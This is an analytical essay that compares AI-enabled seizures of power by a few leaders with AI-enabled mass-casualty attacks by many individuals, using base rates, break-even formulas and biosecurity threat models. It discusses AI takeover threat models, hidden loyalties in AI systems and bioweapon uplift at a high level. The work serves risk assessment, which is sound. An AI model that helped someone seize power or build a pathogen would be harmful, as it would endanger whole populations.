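The lists of coups, self-coups and mass-casualty plots record attempts, and people mostly attempt what they think can succeed. A colonel who would like to rule his country but expects the army to stay loyal to the government doesn't attempt a coup. A man who would like to kill a million people but can't grow a pathogen does something smaller, or nothing. Both have a latent motive, a wish missing from the record because they had no chance to act on it, and obedient AI could give them that chance.

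A simple rule shows how much a record of attempts can hide. Suppose a plotter gains G if he succeeds and loses L if he fails, and puts his chance of success at p. Trying is worthwhile to him when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

An officer who thinks prison or death would be three times as bad as power would be good needs a chance of success above 75% to attempt a coup. If two such officers are equally ambitious, but one sees an 80% chance and the other 10%, the first launches a coup and the second has an uneventful career. In terms of the five factors, the record shows only W × T, the share of people who both want to act and try, so a fall in ambition looks the same as a fall in opportunity.

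### Would-be rulers wait for a chance

The rate of coup attempts in the first decade of this century was less than a third of the rate before 2000. Worse prospects for plotters probably explain most of the drop, because ambition in the world's armies can hardly have fallen by two-thirds so quickly. Motives may also have changed, if officers came to see coups as less respectable. The coups since 2020 also fit this explanation, since they cluster in neighbouring states where armies were losing wars and plotters next door had just succeeded. If ambition is roughly constant, the busiest years measure it better than the quiet ones, but even lists of coup attempts in the 1960s miss the officers who thought their odds were too poor to try.

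Term limits have a similar effect within a single career. In an average year, about 1.3% of leaders attempt a self-coup, but roughly a quarter of presidents try to get around the limit when their last term runs out. Their characters haven't changed, but until then they could keep power legally, so they had no reason to show how much they wanted it.

Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they saw "a clear opportunity". The wish could be there all along but hidden, or the opportunity could create it. For example, a president or chief executive could acquire AI systems that obey them personally for ordinary reasons, such as speed and convenience, and only later be tempted to use them to seize power. Either way, historical rates are too low for a world in which AI offers clear opportunities. Forethought also finds some hope in this, since safeguards that prevent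 such opportunities might stop many leaders from ever considering seizing power.

Not all plotters wait for good odds, though. About half of all coup attempts fail, and Yoon went ahead with little support in his own cabinet. Some would-be rulers overrate their chances or care little about the penalty, so the record already includes many who would have done better to wait.

Even the conduct of established dictators may be a poor guide to what they want. Amodei argues that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. If a dictator wants to do something but never orders it because he expects his police to refuse, his actions won't show that he wanted it.

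### Amodei on ability and motive

Would-be mass murderers are missing from the record for a different reason. Amodei suspects that people who are able to cause mass death are less likely than average to want to. His typical case is a biologist with a career to lose, and he counts Ivins and the mathematician Kaczynski as exceptions.

An invented example shows how such a correlation would distort the record. Suppose a country has a million unskilled people, of whom one in 1,000 would release a plague if they could, and 10,000 skilled biologists, of whom one in 10,000 would. Then 1,000 unskilled people and one biologist are willing to attack. If only the skilled can act, the country has one attacker, and anyone studying the case might conclude that the danger comes from educated people. If an AI gave everyone the biologist's skill, the country would have 1,001 attackers.

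Amodei expects that if AI removed the limits on ability, a substantial number of people with the motive but little skill would begin mass-casualty attacks, as already happens with crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings. He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about the risk added up over millions of people and a few years.

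There are several reasons to doubt that the hidden population of would-be attackers is large. START's data include failures and plots, so a lack of skill keeps people out of the data only if they judged the task hopeless and never started, or left no trace. It also doesn't deter everyone, since the people who try generally have little relevant skill.

The behaviour of trained biologists is also somewhat reassuring. Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that people with the skills to use a bioweapon don't necessarily want to.

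That evidence is weak. At 10,000 a year, the country has trained about 250,000 such biologists since 2001. If none of them had killed anyone with a biological weapon, the rule of three would put the upper end of the 95% range for the share who do so at about one in 80,000. That is not far below the rough estimate that one in 50,000 Westerners commits terrorism of any kind. Most biologists have never worked with dangerous pathogens, and if only a tenth have relevant skills, the upper end rises to one in 8,000. The lack of attacks shows that murderous biologists are rare, but it can't show that biologists are more peaceful than other people, as a negative correlation requires.

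It is also unclear how soon AI will give people the ability they lack. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five biology laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 model or the ordinary internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. These findings could both be right, because a small chance of success can double and still be small. Stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do now.

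Batalis also told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what has stopped people. Her total is lower than START's 28 since 1990, presumably because she counts more strictly. On either count, there are too few attacks for any statistical test to distinguish a shortage of knowledge from a shortage of willing attackers.

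### Why so few people use simple methods

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, avoids much of this difficulty in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) by looking at attacks that take almost no skill. One person with poison could contaminate a pharmacy's stock, and one person with a car could kill dozens of pedestrians with very little planning. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into Tylenol painkiller capsules in the Chicago area, killing seven people and causing a recall that cost about $100 million. Hundreds of millions of people could do something similar on any day, and very few ever have. Pinker concludes that hardly anybody wants to cause as much harm as possible, and he gives the risk from malicious individuals a fairly low priority.

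This is a better test of motive than the record of biological attacks, because everybody has the ability. But someone who wants to end the human race gains nothing by running over a dozen people, so a few such people could exist without ever appearing in Pinker's evidence. Methods also spread by imitation. Cars had been available for a century, but vehicle attacks in Europe multiplied only after a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice in July 2016 and killed 86 people. A count of attacks in 2010 would therefore have been a poor forecast for 2017.

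Torres had already argued for the opposite emphasis in 2016, saying that scholars should worry more about anyone who expresses a wish to destroy humanity or civilisation, because emerging technologies with both good and harmful uses are making small groups and even single people far more destructive. If Torres is right, the past death toll was low partly because a large attack took so much competence, and the competence required is falling.

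Much of the dispute arises because Pinker and Torres focus on different quantities. Pinker's evidence supports a very low figure for W, the share of people who want to do harm. Torres is mainly concerned with N, the number of people who could do it, and H, the harm each could do. A technology that greatly increased N and H could make the risk serious even if Pinker is right about W.

Mass shootings allow a rough estimate of W among people with an easy method. Researchers have counted roughly 200 public shootings with at least four dead in the United States since the mid-1960s. About 400 million people have been American adults at some point in that time, so around one in two million has committed such a massacre. Many of the killers were targeting a particular workplace, school or family, and a pandemic would not have served their purpose. But the estimate misses anyone who would shrink from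 shooting people face to face but could release a virus from a distance. Guns are also unusually easy to get in the United States, and the rate is lower in most rich countries.

Most terrorists are even less likely than mass shooters to want unlimited killing, because they want political results. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, remarked that terrorists wanted many people watching rather than many people dead. The Irish Republican Army often telephoned warnings before its bombs went off. It could have killed far more people with the same bombs, but it would have lost support at home and in America. A pandemic would be even worse for such a movement, since it would kill the people the movement claims to represent.

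Jenkins later revised his remark, because groups such as al-Qaeda wanted both the audience and the deaths. Al-Qaeda also had political aims, and it did not think killing thousands of Americans would defeat them. Amodei raises the possibility that advances in biology could allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry. A weapon that spared the attacker's own side would suit some groups that have so far had good reason to avoid biological weapons. Political aims could then restrain those groups less, even if the aims stayed the same.

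### What surveys find

Surveys can reach people who have never attacked anybody. The best-known attempt to measure a general wish for destruction is the "need for chaos" scale, on which respondents rate how much they agree with seven statements. One reads "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries". Another describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again, which is close to RISE's plan.

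*Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) used large representative samples from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The researchers grouped respondents by their patterns of answers and found that some seemed to want chaos to rebuild society, while others enjoyed destruction for its own sake. According to PsyPost (2022), about 20% had a high need for chaos, although the researchers cautioned that many of them imagined rebuilding institutions without violence. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* gives about 15% for the United States.

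These percentages depend heavily on what counts as "high". In earlier English-language samples, the most common score on the scale was the lowest possible. A method that divides people into groups will still produce a highest group, whose members can differ clearly from everyone else without agreeing strongly with every statement.

Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave a translation of the scale to 817 German speakers. They also found that its seven statements measure two attitudes, enjoyment of destruction and a desire for chaos as a way to rebuild, and that people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. High scorers were more likely to justify political violence and to say they would use illegal or violent means for political ends. This supports the idea that the scale measures something relevant, but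 stated intentions don't show whether people would act on them.

The scale also mixes the two motives that the ranking of AI risks tries to separate. Its designers think people turn to chaos when they feel shut out and want status, because tearing down the existing order might put them on top of the next one. On that account, many chaos-seekers want a kind of power. Asahara, who turned to mass killing after he lost an election, is an extreme example.

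Survey answers greatly overstate how many people would act. Ticking a box is easy and carries no risk, and the two statements above ask about enjoyment and fantasy, not about what the respondent would do. All seven statements are worded in favour of chaos, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read look chaotic. The designers later added two statements in favour of order to deal with this, but Bertrams and Krispenz think those two measure a lack of interest in order instead.

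Careless or joking answers distort a survey most when the true figure is tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one respondent in 1,000 really wants mass destruction, and that 5% answer at random and so say they want it half the time. About 2.6% of the sample will then say they want it, though only 0.1% do, and 96% of those who say so will be careless respondents.

The scores also change over time. When people took the English version twice, between about five weeks and ten months apart, their two scores correlated at about 0.7, which means that one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Many people who look like chaos-seekers in one month therefore do not a few months later. If the wish for chaos often passes before someone can finish the months of work a biological attack takes, the need for patience protects people somewhat better than Amodei fears.

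Surveys can also undercount people with violent wishes. Some people hide these wishes even in an anonymous survey, and the most dangerous may never answer one. Surveys can measure the broader attitudes from which a few killers might come, but their samples are far too small to count the killers themselves. Hruschka used answers from 59,758 adults in 53 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to examine what makes people more or less likely to support terrorism. If one adult in a million were willing to commit mass murder, there would be only about a 6% chance that a sample of that size included even one of them.

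### Dark traits and fanatical beliefs

Psychologists also study "dark" personality traits, usually narcissism, Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness with a taste for thrills), and many researchers add sadism. Bertrams and Krispenz found that people with these traits tended to score higher on the need for chaos. An estimated 1% to 5% of adults would count as psychopaths, depending mainly on the test. Even 1% would be more than 50 million people worldwide, and only a tiny fraction of them ever kill anyone. A dark personality is therefore a poor predictor of mass murder, though it may better predict what somebody would do with power.

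David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people, meaning those high in all four traits, are most dangerous when they rule, and that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had such personalities. People with these traits may also be more likely to seek and gain power. If so, a survey of the public understates how common they are among the people AI would make most powerful.

Althaus has since written about fanaticism with other co-authors. He sees it as a mixture of absolute certainty, a division of the world into good and evil people, and a readiness to use any amount of violence. They judge that it was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800. This finding shows that fanatics are common among those responsible for the worst atrocities, but not how often fanatics commit them. Similarly, we can infer little about how many men rob banks from the fact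 that most bank robbers are men.

A rival explanation is that atrocities depend mainly on opportunity. The Mongols killed on an enormous scale without needing to think their enemies evil, and European colonisers did so against peoples who could not resist. If a large enough imbalance of power leads to atrocity, the motive is widespread and atrocities are rare only because few people get the chance. However, the United States had an extraordinary military lead after the Cold War and, although it fought destructive wars, it did not behave as the Mongols did. Its restraint suggests that the values and institutions of the powerful also matter.

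### Which record misses more?

The evidence on how common the wish for mass destruction might be covers a vast range.

| Evidence | Share of people | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Led a known attempt since 1945 to kill thousands or more | Under 1 in a billion adults | Misses nearly everyone without the means |
| Committed a public mass shooting in the United States | About 1 in 2 million adults | Includes killers with narrow targets |
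| Committed a terrorist attack in a Western country | About 1 in 50,000 adults | Includes attacks that were not meant to kill |
| Has a high need for chaos | 15–20% of those surveyed | Counts fantasies and careless answers |

The last row is almost useless for estimating who would act. The shooting figure seems the most informative, because it comes from the behaviour of people who had the means. If everyone who commits such a massacre would have preferred to cause a plague, the count of six groups since 1945 understates how common the motive is by a factor of at least 500.

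The record for rulers can't be wrong by nearly that much. If a quarter of presidents at the end of their last term try to stay, the share who want to can be at most four times as high, since it can't exceed 100%. But so few junior officers and ministers ever attempt a coup that the share who want power could be many times what the record shows.

So the record of mass killing probably misses a larger share of the people with the motive than the record of power-seeking does. Allowing for this narrows the gap between how common the two motives are, but doesn't close it. Comparing a quarter of presidents with one adult in a billion gives a ratio of about 250 million to one, and using the shooting figure instead lowers it to about 500,000 to one. The drop makes little difference if equal numbers of people have each capability, but it could matter a great deal if far more people can get a bioweapon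 than can get into a position to seize power.

The ratio is also inflated because it counts presidents who tried for a third term, and most of them wanted only that. Far fewer would want to rule forever without elections, courts or rivals, and no record shows how many, because no president has had that choice. A fair comparison would be between how many people want permanent tyranny and how many want mass death, but the records don't measure either directly.

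### Heads of AI companies

Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, but neither historical record covers them. They are not terrorists, and Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would exclude them unless they also held public office.

The record of people who have led frontier AI companies is almost no evidence of whether they would seize a state if they could. Suppose there have been ten such leaders and none has tried. Even if each had had a real opportunity, that would be compatible with about one in four such people being willing. None of them has had such an opportunity, so the evidence is weaker still.

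Amodei, who is one of these people, calls it "somewhat awkward" to say that AI companies are a risk. He ranks them as a smaller risk than China's government, democracies that lead in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Companies have the expertise, the computers and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to build to rule would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control them. His ranking reflects what each group could do more than what its leaders want, so it doesn't fill the gap in the record.

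Corporate takeovers are common and show that executives like to control more, but they are legal, and the buyer pays the owners. A high rate of takeovers therefore shows ambition within the rules, while the argument about AI depends on how often executives would break those rules. Most business crime is about money, so a cartel or a false set of accounts is poor evidence of a wish to govern.

Founders' control of their firms comes closer. When a company sells shares to the public, its founder can give up control or arrange to keep it, much as a president must leave or find a way to stay. Mark Zuckerberg kept control of Meta. He holds most of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock because his shares carry ten votes each. This shows that some founders care a great deal about not being removable. But investors knew the terms when they bought, and many founders justify keeping control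 as popular presidents do, by saying that the enterprise needs them.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The case shows that a company head's power is still limited by employees, who can decide who controls an AI company much as soldiers decide who wins a coup. If AI systems did the employees' work, a chief executive would lose their support but would no longer need it. Altman broke no law, and the case is not evidence that he wanted to rule anything but his company.

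Civilians who lead coups are at least trying to take over a state, but most of them are ministers or politicians who count on the army to follow. Private plotters have had to hire their own soldiers. In 2004 Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer, and dozens of other men on their way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. Mann said wealthy backers had financed the plot. Such cases are too few to give a rate, and nobody knows how many rich people would have tried if soldiers had been easier to hire.

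A few companies once had their own armies. The English East India Company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, after its troops defeated the local rulers, and it governed much of India until 1858. The Dutch East India Company conquered territory in what is now Indonesia. Both had charters that allowed them to wage war, and they fought far from home against people whom their own governments did not protect, so a modern technology company in its own country faces very different limits. Still, among the possible stand-ins, only these two companies had the capability in question, and both used it to rule.

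## How does the comparison change with the number of people who hold the capability?

Far fewer people want to commit mass murder than want power, but mass murder could still be the larger danger if AI gives enough people the means to commit it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues, like Amodei, that one attacker among many capable people is enough to cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that technology keeps increasing the number of people one person can kill, from perhaps five with a rock to 100 with a bomb and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945.

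Nuclear weapons are an awkward example because nobody has ever been able to use one alone. They greatly increased the harm a single weapon could do, but the number of people in a position to set one off stayed tiny. Guns and explosives spread much more widely. Whether the means of making a plague would spread like nuclear weapons or like guns matters at least as much as how many people want to make one.

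### The chance that at least one person tries

Let p be the chance that one person makes an attempt in a given year. The chance that this person does not is 1 − p. If N people decide independently, the chance that none of them tries is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If N people hold the capability and each has a very small chance p of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of attempts. Ten people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance are about as likely to produce an attempt as a million people who each have a 1 in 100 million chance.

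Independence means that one person's decision makes nobody else's more or less likely. People can still differ in how likely they are to try. If 19 people out of 20 would never try and the other has a 20% chance of trying, the average is 1% and the chance of at least one attempt is 20%. If all 20 have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one attempt is nearly the same, at 18%.

Clustering matters more. Suppose nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps during a crisis, each of the 20 has a 10% chance of trying. Each person's average is still 1% a year, but the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year falls to about 9%, because attempts tend to come in the same year. Coups cluster like this, and so did vehicle attacks in Europe. Clustering changes which of the two risks is larger only if one group's attempts cluster much more than the other's.

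The formula is also easy to misuse over longer periods. If each of the 20 has an independent 1% chance of trying every year, there is an 87% chance of at least one attempt within ten years. If instead one such person in 100 is determined to seize power and the rest never would, there is an 18% chance that the 20 include a determined one, and that chance does not rise over time unless new people take over. Rates per leader-year cannot distinguish these two cases.

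### Twenty leaders and ten million others

Suppose 20 people control frontier AI systems, and each has a 1% chance a year of attempting to seize power. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Suppose also that ten million people could use AI to cause mass death, and let q be the chance that any one of them tries in a year. The two groups are equally likely to produce an attempt when

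(1 − q)^10,000,000 = 0.99^20

which gives a q of about 0.00000002, or one in 50 million. This is the break-even rate, the share of people with access who would have to be willing to attack for the two risks to be equal. For small chances there is a shortcut, which is to divide the expected number of seizures (20 × 1%, or 0.2) by ten million.

The 1% is an assumption, though it is close to the historical rate of 1.3 self-coups per 100 leader-years for all countries together.

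The world's adults have lived roughly 250 billion person-years since 1945. Six known groups in that time took practical steps towards killing thousands of people or more, which is one attempt per 42 billion person-years. The break-even rate of one in 50 million is about 800 times higher. If the historical rate correctly reflected how common the motive is, ten million capable people would make an attempt about once in 4,000 years.

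The record certainly misses some plots. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, reports only about eight publicly known incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, at least 30 times the recorded rate. If the record of mass-casualty plots were equally incomplete, the gap would shrink from 800 to about 27, and latent motive would have to account for the rest.

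The United States has had roughly 200 public mass shootings since the mid-1960s, over about 12 billion adult person-years. That is one for every 60 million person-years, which is very close to the break-even rate. If all these killers would have released a plague had they known how, and if people elsewhere were equally violent, ten million capable people would be about as likely as the 20 leaders to produce an attempt. If only one killer in ten would have done so, the chance would be about a tenth of the leaders'.

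The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of people who hold the capability, always with 20 leaders. Each cell gives the break-even rate and, in brackets, how many times higher it is than the known rate of one in 42 billion.

| Each leader's yearly chance of trying | Chance that at least one leader tries | 100,000 people can cause mass death | 10 million can | 1 billion can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
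| 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 5 million (8,000) | 1 in 500 million (80) | 1 in 50 billion (0.8) |
| 1% | 18% | 1 in 500,000 (80,000) | 1 in 50 million (800) | 1 in 5 billion (8) |
| 3% | 46% | 1 in 160,000 (250,000) | 1 in 16 million (2,500) | 1 in 1.6 billion (25) |

The answer varies by a factor of about 300,000 across the table. With 100,000 capable people, power-seeking is the larger risk unless the record of mass-casualty plots is almost worthless as a guide to motive. With a billion capable people and leaders as restrained as in the top row, mass killing is the larger risk at the known rate, even with no latent motive.

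### Chance of success and harm

Attempts matter only for the harm they lead to. Let s and S be the chances that a seizure and an attack succeed, and let H and h be the harm if they do. The two risks are then equal when

q = (20 × p / N) × (s / S) × (H / h).

About half of all coup attempts have succeeded, so s might be 50% for coups. Plots to use unconventional weapons have succeeded in causing mass casualties far less often. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives figures from START's database. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to a release and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. The 89 biological plots led to 23 releases and the 42 radiological plots to three, and none of these caused 100 casualties.

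Of the 518 plots, 11 (2%) caused 100 casualties or more. Putting 2% for S and 50% for s makes the break-even rate 25 times higher, or one in 2 million a year. But the 2% figure understates the attackers' chance of success in this example, because the ten million people are all able to cause mass death, while many of the plotters in the database failed because they were not. A calculation can include everyone who might try and give them a low chance of success, or include only those who are able and give them a higher one. Combining the smaller number of people with the lower chance counts the same lack of ability twice.

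If a seizure of power were ten times as bad as an attack, the break-even rate would also be ten times higher. Attacks can be repeated, and 20 of them do roughly 20 times the harm of one, but a group can take permanent control of a country only once. The probability of at least one event is therefore a better measure for seizures, and the expected number of events is better for attacks. The two are close when attempts are rare. But if a billion people could attack and one in 50 million did so each year, there would be 20 attacks a year, and the probability of at least one, though close to 100%, would not reflect their total harm.

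### How many people could make a virus?

Righetti has tried to replace the invented N with an estimate. The study covers individuals and very small groups who make a known virus to start an epidemic, and leaves out anthrax and attacks by states. It combines case studies, expert interviews and a survey, and compares the world now with one in which AI has raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make the virus, and also helps with planning. In the second case, no company has yet put safeguards on the AI.

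| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people with some money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory, now | 20% | 1% | about 0.1% |
| The same, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| The same, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

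Righetti estimates that 89,000 people have the capability now and that 981,000 would have it with AI. These figures exclude people who could do the laboratory work but would be stopped by something else. The yearly chance that someone with the capability causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk would grow only sevenfold while the number of capable people grew elevenfold, because most of the newcomers would be less likely to try than the PhDs.

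Righetti gives the PhDs the highest rate because they are more aware that the option exists and have better reason to expect success. Amodei expects more skilled people to be less likely to have the motive. Both could be right if biologists are less likely to want a plague, but those who want one are more likely to try to cause it.

If 981,000 people have the capability, about one in 5 million would have to try each year to match the expected number of attempts by the 20 leaders. Righetti's figures imply that about one in 20 million would try, a quarter of that rate. If half of the attempted seizures succeed and a fifth of the released viruses cause an epidemic, as Righetti estimates, the yearly chance is about 10% for a seizure of power and 1% for an epidemic. But Righetti's 90% range for the epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%, so either risk could be the larger, even if each leader's yearly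 chance of trying were exactly 1%.

The rate at which people would try is the weakest part of the estimate. Righetti counts about two past cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon, which gives 0.01 per million a year. For comparison, Righetti divides the 32 plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War by 400 million person-years to get roughly 0.1 per million. But the 400 million looks like a number of people rather than person-years. The American population since 1945 adds up to about 19 billion person-years, which would give 0.002 per million, about 50 times lower. In the survey, answers about science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million, and Righetti thought some of the higher ones came from people who misunderstood the question.

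Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the study. Their median estimates were slightly lower than the study's, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Their agreement is weaker support than separate studies would be, because they were reviewing Righetti's own model.

Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those willing to put in one month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI that shortened a year's work to three months would therefore quadruple the number who finished, even if no more people started.

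### Who is the likely culprit?

Righetti's groups differ in both size and skill, and it isn't obvious which group is more dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of this trade-off. An attacker has to pass a series of independent steps, from intending harm to releasing an organism. The chance of passing each step depends on the attacker's power, meaning resources and skill, and follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). It is near zero for the weakest attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100% for the strongest. The number of attackers follows a power law, so there are far fewer attackers at higher levels of power.

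To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are a million weak actors, 10,000 middling ones and 100 strong ones, whose chances of passing any one step are 10%, 50% and 90%. In each group, the number who would succeed if they all tried is the number of actors multiplied by their chance of passing every step.

| Steps | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 90 |
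| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 81 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 73 |
| 5 | 10 | 313 | 59 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 39 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 35 |

With one or two steps, weak actors are the most likely culprits because there are so many of them. Middling actors overtake them at three steps, and strong actors lead at eight or more, because each step stops nine-tenths of the remaining weak actors but only one-tenth of the strong ones.

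According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, the model implies that if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably behind it, although weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. An AI that did some of the steps for its user would have much the same effect as moving up the table.

The first result supports the ranking of AI risks less than it may seem to. It concerns who is probably responsible once an attack has occurred, not how likely an attack is. The powerful actor in the model is also one that makes a biological weapon, such as a government, and need not want to take over a country. Finally, the example above assumes that everyone has the same motive. If weak actors were 100 times as likely to want an attack, they would still be more likely than powerful actors to be responsible at four steps.

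The model's third result is that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an attacker most. Suppose a weak actor has a 90% chance of completing each of seven steps and a 0.1% chance of completing the eighth. Making the first seven certain only about doubles the chance of overall success, while raising the eighth to 10% multiplies it by 100. So an AI that helps with only the hardest step might raise the chance of success far more than one that helps with all the others.

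### Montague's reply

Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, thinks there is one such step and that AI can't make it easier. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that anyone who designs a new organism to cause a global catastrophe must test whether it spreads in the real world. He estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps.

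His reason is that spread depends mostly on the surroundings. Much of the success of the virus that causes COVID-19 came from people who passed it on without feeling ill, and nobody could have predicted that from its 25 genes alone. He compares the problem to solving Y = X + 7 without being told either number, which is impossible however intelligent the solver is. Tests on caged animals are a poor substitute for observing people in their daily lives. Testing also has to start again whenever the designer changes the organism, because a change can affect how people behave. A more severe disease may keep its victims at home. Someone who tested prototypes by releasing them would risk being discovered, since any effect large enough to measure easily would also be visible to the authorities.

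Montague concludes that only deliberate and well-funded attackers could create such an organism. Lone individuals lack the money, and states have easier ways to make war. He thinks the most worrying actors are medium-sized organisations with an ideology, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, as he summarizes them, found that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". But the first result in their abstract is that the culprit is probably a powerful actor. Montague seems to have treated their second result, about what happens as steps disappear, as the main one. His argument is closer to an application of their third result than a correction, and he acknowledges their point that a single very hard step might change their conclusion. If he is right about that step, his conclusion and their first result largely agree.

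Montague argues from general principles and does not measure how difficult the step is, so the range from tens of thousands to tens of millions is a judgement. Righetti accepts that an attacker could be sure a virus would spread only after extensive testing, but thinks an attacker could gamble on releasing one without that testing, and puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20%. They disagree partly because they are counting different things. Montague is concerned with new organisms that could threaten the whole world, and thinks known diseases are less dangerous because doctors already understand them. Righetti counts any epidemic that kills 10,000 people.

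Montague's view amounts to a much smaller N. If only 1,000 organisations could mount such an attack, one in 5,000 of them would have to try each year to match the 20 leaders. That is a much higher rate than one person in 50 million, but we can't tell from a rate per adult whether organisations would reach it.

### Defences and detection

Safeguards against misuse can reduce any of the factors. Companies that refuse dangerous requests reduce the number of capable people, screening DNA orders reduces the chance of success, and vaccines reduce the harm. If refusals stopped 99.9% of the ten million, 10,000 would remain, and the break-even rate would rise to one in 50,000 a year. But those who got past the refusals would probably be more determined than average, and a single leak of an unrestricted model could bring the number back to ten million.

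Montague expects biotechnology to increasingly favour defenders. A vaccine does not have to spread by itself, so defenders can skip the hardest step, and they can correct mistakes as they see the results. He adds that progress can lower the difficulty of an attacker's early steps no further than zero, while defences have no obvious limit. But Amodei worries about the early steps becoming that easy, and a defence that will exist in ten years does not protect anyone from an attack next year. Montague also recommends putting less effort into controlling who can buy biological tools and more into intelligence, since a group rich enough to pass his hardest step could get round the controls anyway, but that advice depends on lone attackers being harmless.

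Larger plots are more likely to be detected. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* uses the at-least-one formula to estimate how long conspiracies can stay secret, with p as the yearly chance that any one member gives the secret away. If that chance is 1%, a plot of two people has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, a plot of 50 has a 39% chance, and a plot of 500 is almost certain to leak.

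The evidence on terrorists fits this pattern. Righetti cites research in which lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for members of groups. But other studies he cites found that between 21% and 76% of lone attackers had revealed something, depending on what the researchers counted.

If obedient AI replaced a would-be ruler's soldiers and officials, the plot could shrink from hundreds of people to a handful, and one of the main ways of discovering it in time would disappear. AI would make less difference to a lone attacker's secrecy, because he already has no accomplices.

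### Rivals with equal means

The calculation so far adds up the risks from the 20 leaders. If they are rivals with equal means, they also protect against one another. As a crude assumption, suppose a leader facing 19 equals has a one in 20 chance of success. The expected number of successful seizures then falls to 0.01 a year, from 0.2 if every attempt worked. If every attack by the ten million succeeded, the break-even rate would be one in a billion, only about 40 times the known rate.

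Rivals may also prevent attempts. A leader who will act only with a 75% chance of success might have that chance if no rival were equally powerful, but not otherwise. But rivals help only if they notice an attempt and are willing to resist it. Hidden loyalties inside an AI system could keep them from noticing, and several leaders might agree to share power. If one project pulls far ahead of the others, nearly all the risk comes from the few people who control it, and an average over 20 leaders understates how likely those few are to try.

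People who want to cause a plague do not hold one another back like this, and an attack that attracts attention may even inspire others.

Two hypothetical worlds show how much the number of people with the capability matters. In both, one person in 60 million attempts an attack each year, the same rate as American mass shooters, and a fifth of them succeed. Each leader has a 1% chance of trying to seize power.

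| | Access restricted | Access widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with the strongest AI | 5 | 20 |
| Chance that a seizure succeeds | 50% | 5% |
| Expected successful seizures a year | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| People who could cause mass death | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.00003 | 0.3 |

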